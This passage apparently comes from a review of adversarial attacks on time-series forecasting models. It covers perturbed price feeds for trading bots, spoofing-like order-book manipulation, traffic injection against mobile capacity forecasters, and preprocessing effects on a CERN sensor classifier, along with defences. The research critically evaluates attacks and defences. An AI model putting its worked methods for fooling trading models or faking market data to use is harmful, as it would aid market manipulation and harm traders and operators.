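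Each trading bot takes 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes, computes 17 features from them, and predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The three neural networks that Nehemya and colleagues tested were right about two-thirds of the time. Prices change too quickly for an attacker to compute a new perturbation for every input, so the researchers computed one fixed perturbation in advance, using 120 samples from three days in January 2018, and added it to inputs from the following six weeks.

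The perturbation changed the closing price by about 0.02%, or 3.6 cents for the cheapest group of shares, which had an average price of $141. With the perturbation added, the networks predicted a rise for 89.55% to 93.93% of inputs, depending on the price group. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on how often the networks predicted a rise.

These success rates include many inputs for which the network would have predicted a rise anyway. Half the test inputs came before a rise and half before a fall, so an unattacked network probably predicts a rise for about half of them. The paper also reports an "untargeted fooling rate" of 39.58% to 43.93%, which almost exactly equals the success rates minus 50%. The paper defines this rate as the share of inputs misclassified, but it seems to count changed predictions instead, because random noise gave a rate of only 16% to 18%, well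 below the networks' ordinary error rate of about a third. If so, the attack reversed about 79% to 88% of the predictions of a fall, which is still a strong result for such a small change.

The attack did worst in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a perturbation computed from ordinary trading days could not easily make the networks predict a rise after a steep drop.

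The experiment ended at the prediction and no bot placed a trade, so the results don't show whether the attacker would have made money or how the market would have reacted. The algorithm limits only the size of the perturbation, so the altered closing price could exceed the altered high.

Overlapping inputs are a larger problem. The perturbation has a separate value for each of the 25 minutes. If a bot makes a prediction every minute, the newest price becomes the second newest a minute later and needs a different alteration. Nehemya and colleagues tested randomly sampled inputs, so their tests did not reveal this conflict. If the bot stores the prices it receives, an attacker who repeats the pattern can line it up with the bot's input only once every 25 minutes. If the bot downloads all 25 minutes of prices for each prediction, the attacker can alter every download differently, but the bot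 could notice that old prices have changed.

A change of 0.02% in a share's price would be very hard to see on a chart. A share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.63% typically moves about 0.08% in one minute, if its movement is spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours. Checking a second source may not expose the change immediately either, because two honest suppliers that record the price three or four seconds apart would typically differ by about 0.02%.

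The defender has a better chance of detecting the pattern over many inputs, because the attacker adds the same one each time. If the legitimate differences between two suppliers are independent from one input to the next, averaging over 100 inputs reduces them to about 0.002%, a tenth of the perturbation. The defender would have to try all 25 possible starting points for the pattern, which a computer can do quickly.

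Nehemya and colleagues also tested the perturbation on networks it was not computed for, and it succeeded 93% to 95% of the time on IBM and Apple shares. They think it worked because the three networks shared the code that computes the features. Traders who use the same open-source bot could therefore share a weakness. Large pretrained forecasters could create a similar problem if many companies run identical copies.

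### Trading to move the price

An attacker who can't alter the feed can still change the data by trading. The resulting prices and orders are real, so comparing data sources won't expose the attack. The risk then depends on how much the trading costs, how other traders react, and whether market surveillance mistakes the orders for honest trading.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, studied attacks through the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Their victim models used an average of the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each:

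$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $p_i$ is a price and $s_i$ the number of shares. Suppose the book contains only an order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and an order to sell 100 at $10.02. The average is $10.01. If the attacker offers to buy another 300 shares at $10.00, the average falls to $10.004, although nobody has traded and the best prices are the same.

The attacker in this example needs $3,000 to back the order but loses nothing by cancelling it before anyone accepts it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore measure the capital an attack needs separately from its cost. They also measure the size of the attacker's orders relative to the rest of the order book.

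Goldblum and colleagues trained models to use one minute of order-book data to predict whether the average price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. On shares in Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, the models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers note that even profitable models usually beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. A victim whose model is wrong this often must already withstand many mistakes, so an attacker probably has to cause a long run of errors in one direction to gain much.

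The simulation keeps each added order in the book until a trade happens at its price. But the other orders come from historical data, so the other traders cannot react to the attacker. Real traders might cancel their orders or trade against the new ones. Nehemya and colleagues argue that the method is limited to thinly traded shares, because in a busy market the book can change completely before the attacker finishes.

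On historical data, the attack algorithm produced the same patterns as spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that orders computed by an algorithm may be harder to detect than orders designed by a person.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) studied an attack through to the attacker's payoff. He simulated a market with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. The attacker could see the order book but not the market maker's strategy. It trained a simple substitute model to predict the next price move, computed FGSM perturbations for that model, and turned them into small orders.

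The attack reduced the market maker's average profit to 67% of its usual level. However, a trader who placed the same kind of small orders at random reduced it to 71%, so the adversarial calculation added little. The market maker was also unusually easy to influence. Its strategy depended on which side of the order book held more shares, but not on how many more, so one small order could reverse its response when the two sides were nearly equal.

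The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, in the simulation's units of money, while the investors' average loss fell from about 4,000 to 2,000. On these rounded figures, the attacker would have to control about 25 of the 40 investors to break even. Miot says a profitable version of the attack would need more work.

The cost of trading also limits attacks that researchers have tested by editing prices directly. Dang-Nhu and colleagues motivate their attack with a trader who moves a share price by buying and selling. But in their experiment, the attacker can change any of the 241 daily prices in the input while the true future prices stay the same. A real trader would have to start almost a year before the forecast and pay for every trade, and the trades might also move the price being forecast.

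Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could carry out their indirect attack on a share's forecast by investing in other shares, which they think is harder to detect. But the attacker may then have to move several prices instead of one.

Surveillance programs look for suspicious patterns in orders and trades. According to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), early detectors used expert-written rules or simple statistics, while newer ones use neural networks. One such network learned to reconstruct market data from Thailand and flagged cases it reconstructed badly, including "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which a fraudster drives up a price and then sells. Because attacks are rare, most of these detectors' alarms may be false, as with detectors that look for altered series.

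*Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) cites research showing that statistical analysis can detect manipulation after it happens. Detection at that point is too late to help the victim, but it can still deter the attacker because an exchange can trace orders to the account that placed them. A fine or ban reduces the expected payoff even if the attack succeeds.

### Altering a live stream

Many systems forecast continuously as new readings arrive. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, identify three constraints on attacks against such systems:

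- Successive inputs overlap, so one altered reading affects several forecasts.
- The attacker can't go back and change readings that the model has already used.
- The attacker doesn't know the future values that determine how wrong a forecast will be.

FGSM and BIM, as researchers usually apply them, break the last two constraints. They alter the whole input, including old readings, and use the correct answer to compute the loss.

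Miermont and colleagues attacked models that predict how much capacity a mobile network needs. If the forecast is too low, the operator breaks its service agreements, and if it is too high, capacity is wasted. At each step, the attacker estimates future traffic and computes the model's forecast with the current reading $x_t$ unchanged, increased by $\varepsilon$, and decreased by $\varepsilon$. The attacker then picks the option with the highest estimated cost to the operator.

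To add traffic, the attacker sends data from their own phones. To subtract it, they disconnect phones that would otherwise have been sending data all the time. The table shows the results when each change equals 10% of the traffic peak and the attacker has the more accurate of two simulated traffic forecasts:

| Data set | Cost before | Cost after | Service breaches before | Service breaches after |
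|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.13 | 0.31 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| ITU | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The cost score combines wasted capacity with a large penalty for shortages. The attack changed the forecasts by similar amounts in both data sets, but in Milan, more of the original forecasts were only slightly above actual demand, so a small reduction was enough to cause a shortage. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping more spare capacity, but this would increase everyday costs.

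Giving the attacker knowledge of the future makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. When Miermont and colleagues gave the attacker the true future traffic for Milan, the cost rose to as much as 3.1 times its original level, compared with 2.4 times for the attacker in the table. That increase is about 50% larger. Even the attacker in the table had an advantage, because its simulated forecasts were the true values with random noise added. Miermont and colleagues describe the result with these forecasts as an upper limit for a forecaster with the same average error.

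The attacker's phones really send the extra traffic, so a second measurement would confirm it. Unusual traffic could still attract attention. For example, if a cell carries 5% of its peak load before dawn, adding 10% of the peak triples its load. The experiment included no detector, so it doesn't show whether an operator would notice.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) tested a detector. Their white-box attack on forecasts of household electricity use alters fewer than 10% of time steps, altering them when the model's prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next value, is unusually wide. They describe the model as confident at these moments, but a wide interval normally means that it is uncertain.

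The detector examines how inputs cluster inside the victim network. Its F1 score was between 0.018 and 0.266 against INTARG, and between 0.244 and 0.596 against a version without selective timing. If 10% of the steps are altered, a detector that flags every step scores 0.18, so most of the INTARG scores are little better than that. At the lowest score, the detector must have caught fewer than one in ten of the altered steps.

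These scores suggest that attacking fewer time steps can make an attack harder to detect, but they come from only one detector. The headline claim that INTARG increases forecast error by up to 2.42 times is less reliable. That figure compares INTARG with the other attack, not with unattacked forecasts, and counts errors only at the attacked steps. INTARG targets steps where the model is uncertain, so the errors there would probably have been larger than average even without an attack.

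INTARG may also break one of the streaming constraints. It applies FGSM and BIM to an input made up of recent readings. If it changes the whole input, it alters readings the model has already seen.

### Unrealistic attacks and worst-case tests

Miermont and colleagues' constraints apply to data streams. Pierazzi and colleagues more generally require an attack to preserve meaning, look plausible, use only changes the attacker can make, and still work after the defender's preprocessing, such as rounding or smoothing. Real changes also have side effects. For example, a trade meant to move a price also adds to the trading volume.

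Preprocessing alone can make a large difference. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that helps operators at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. The network processes signals from two radiation sensors while a crystal rotates, and detects when the crystal is correctly aligned to deflect stray particles.

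Before the network sees a stretch of signal $x$, the software rescales it:

$$N(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that stretch. The result always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack that changes the rescaled numbers directly usually breaks this rule and produces an input that no sensor signal could have caused. The software also adds zeros to the start of short signals, and a careless attack may change those too.

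With this kind of attack, the network appeared to withstand only 9.5% of 296 attempts. When Fink and colleagues ran the altered signals through the real software and checked them against their limits, the figure rose to 76.7%. About three-quarters of the apparent successes disappeared, so in this case the unrealistic attack had made the danger look much greater than it was.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on financial AI, makes a similar criticism of general research on adversarial attacks. The survey says this research leaves out constraints that are central to finance, including the cost of an attack and the need to reach the data through the market.

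The argument for worst-case tests is that a model can fail without an attacker. Fink and colleagues were concerned about sensor noise and radiation rather than sabotage. Goldblum and colleagues propose using attacks to test trading models before deployment, because running a model on past prices can't show how it would behave in conditions that haven't occurred.

The usefulness of a test that allows unrealistic perturbations depends partly on its result. If no perturbation within a broad limit can change the model's answer, no realistic perturbation within that limit can either. A model that fails the test may still withstand every realistic attack. A pass is reassuring only if the limit includes the realistic attacks, and a small limit on the change at each time step excludes many delays and stretches in time. Even if one attack algorithm fails, a successful perturbation may still exist.

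The realistic test is better for estimating the risk from attackers. The broad test is more useful for comparing two models or finding weaknesses to fix, as long as nobody presents its success rate as the chance of a real attack.

### Frauds that need no adversarial example

Attackers already have simpler ways to profit from markets than adversarial examples. Nehemya and colleagues list false news, stolen company information and hijacked trading accounts. They cite the 2013 hack of the Associated Press news agency, when a false report of an explosion at the White House briefly drove share prices down. The report had to be believable for only a few minutes, and the hackers didn't need to know how any trading model worked.

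These frauds show that criminals have the motive and sometimes the access to attack market data. They also show that criminals have a simpler option than an adversarial attack. Someone who has taken over a trading account can trade with it immediately, without computing a perturbation and hoping that a bot responds as predicted. Nehemya and colleagues argue that their attack is stealthier, since a bot's owner may mistake a 0.02% change for an ordinary data error, whereas a hijacked account leaves conspicuous trades.

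### Defences along the chain

The most direct defence is to prevent access. If a data supplier adds a digital signature to every price, a bot can detect changes made in transit. This doesn't help if the supplier is dishonest or if an attacker breaks into its systems and changes the prices before they are signed.

Comparing feeds from several suppliers also covers those cases. Nehemya and colleagues recommend it but note that an individual trader may not want to pay for several feeds. A regulator could compare the records later, without having to trade within milliseconds.

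Detectors did poorly in Nehemya and colleagues' tests, even though the defender knew the exact perturbation and the share of altered inputs. A nearest-neighbour detector failed to find the altered inputs. A neural network found more of them but raised many false alarms. Both got worse in later weeks, so the defender would have to keep retraining them.

Adversarial training defends a model by retraining it on altered examples. When these made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on genuine data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Guessing would score 50% on both measures, so the attack and the model each lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

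Fink and colleagues had better results with the accelerator network. Retraining raised the share of inputs that withstood the attack by 4.7 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the size of the perturbation, and accuracy on unaltered signals rose from 93.9% to 94.3%. Retraining may have worked better here because a correctly aligned crystal produces a clear change in the signal, whereas the patterns that predict a share price are faint and easy to lose in retraining.

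Liu and colleagues also adapt randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the forecasts. A small alteration can then shift the combined forecast by no more than an amount they can calculate. The noise must be large enough to mask the alteration, which may make forecasts from unaltered data less accurate. Zeng and colleagues warn that researchers have tested many defences for financial models only on simplified benchmarks.

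Operators of live systems can also make the future harder for an attacker to predict. Miermont and colleagues suggest restricting access to traffic measurements or adding noise to the published figures, because their attack does less damage when the attacker forecasts traffic poorly.

If a system regularly retrains on its own stream, altered data can also harm the models it trains later. Miermont and colleagues trained new models on altered traffic and tested them on genuine traffic. With changes of 10% of the peak, adversarial changes raised the cost score by 0.01 to 0.08, while random ones raised it by 0.10. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage may therefore do better with random changes than with adversarial ones.
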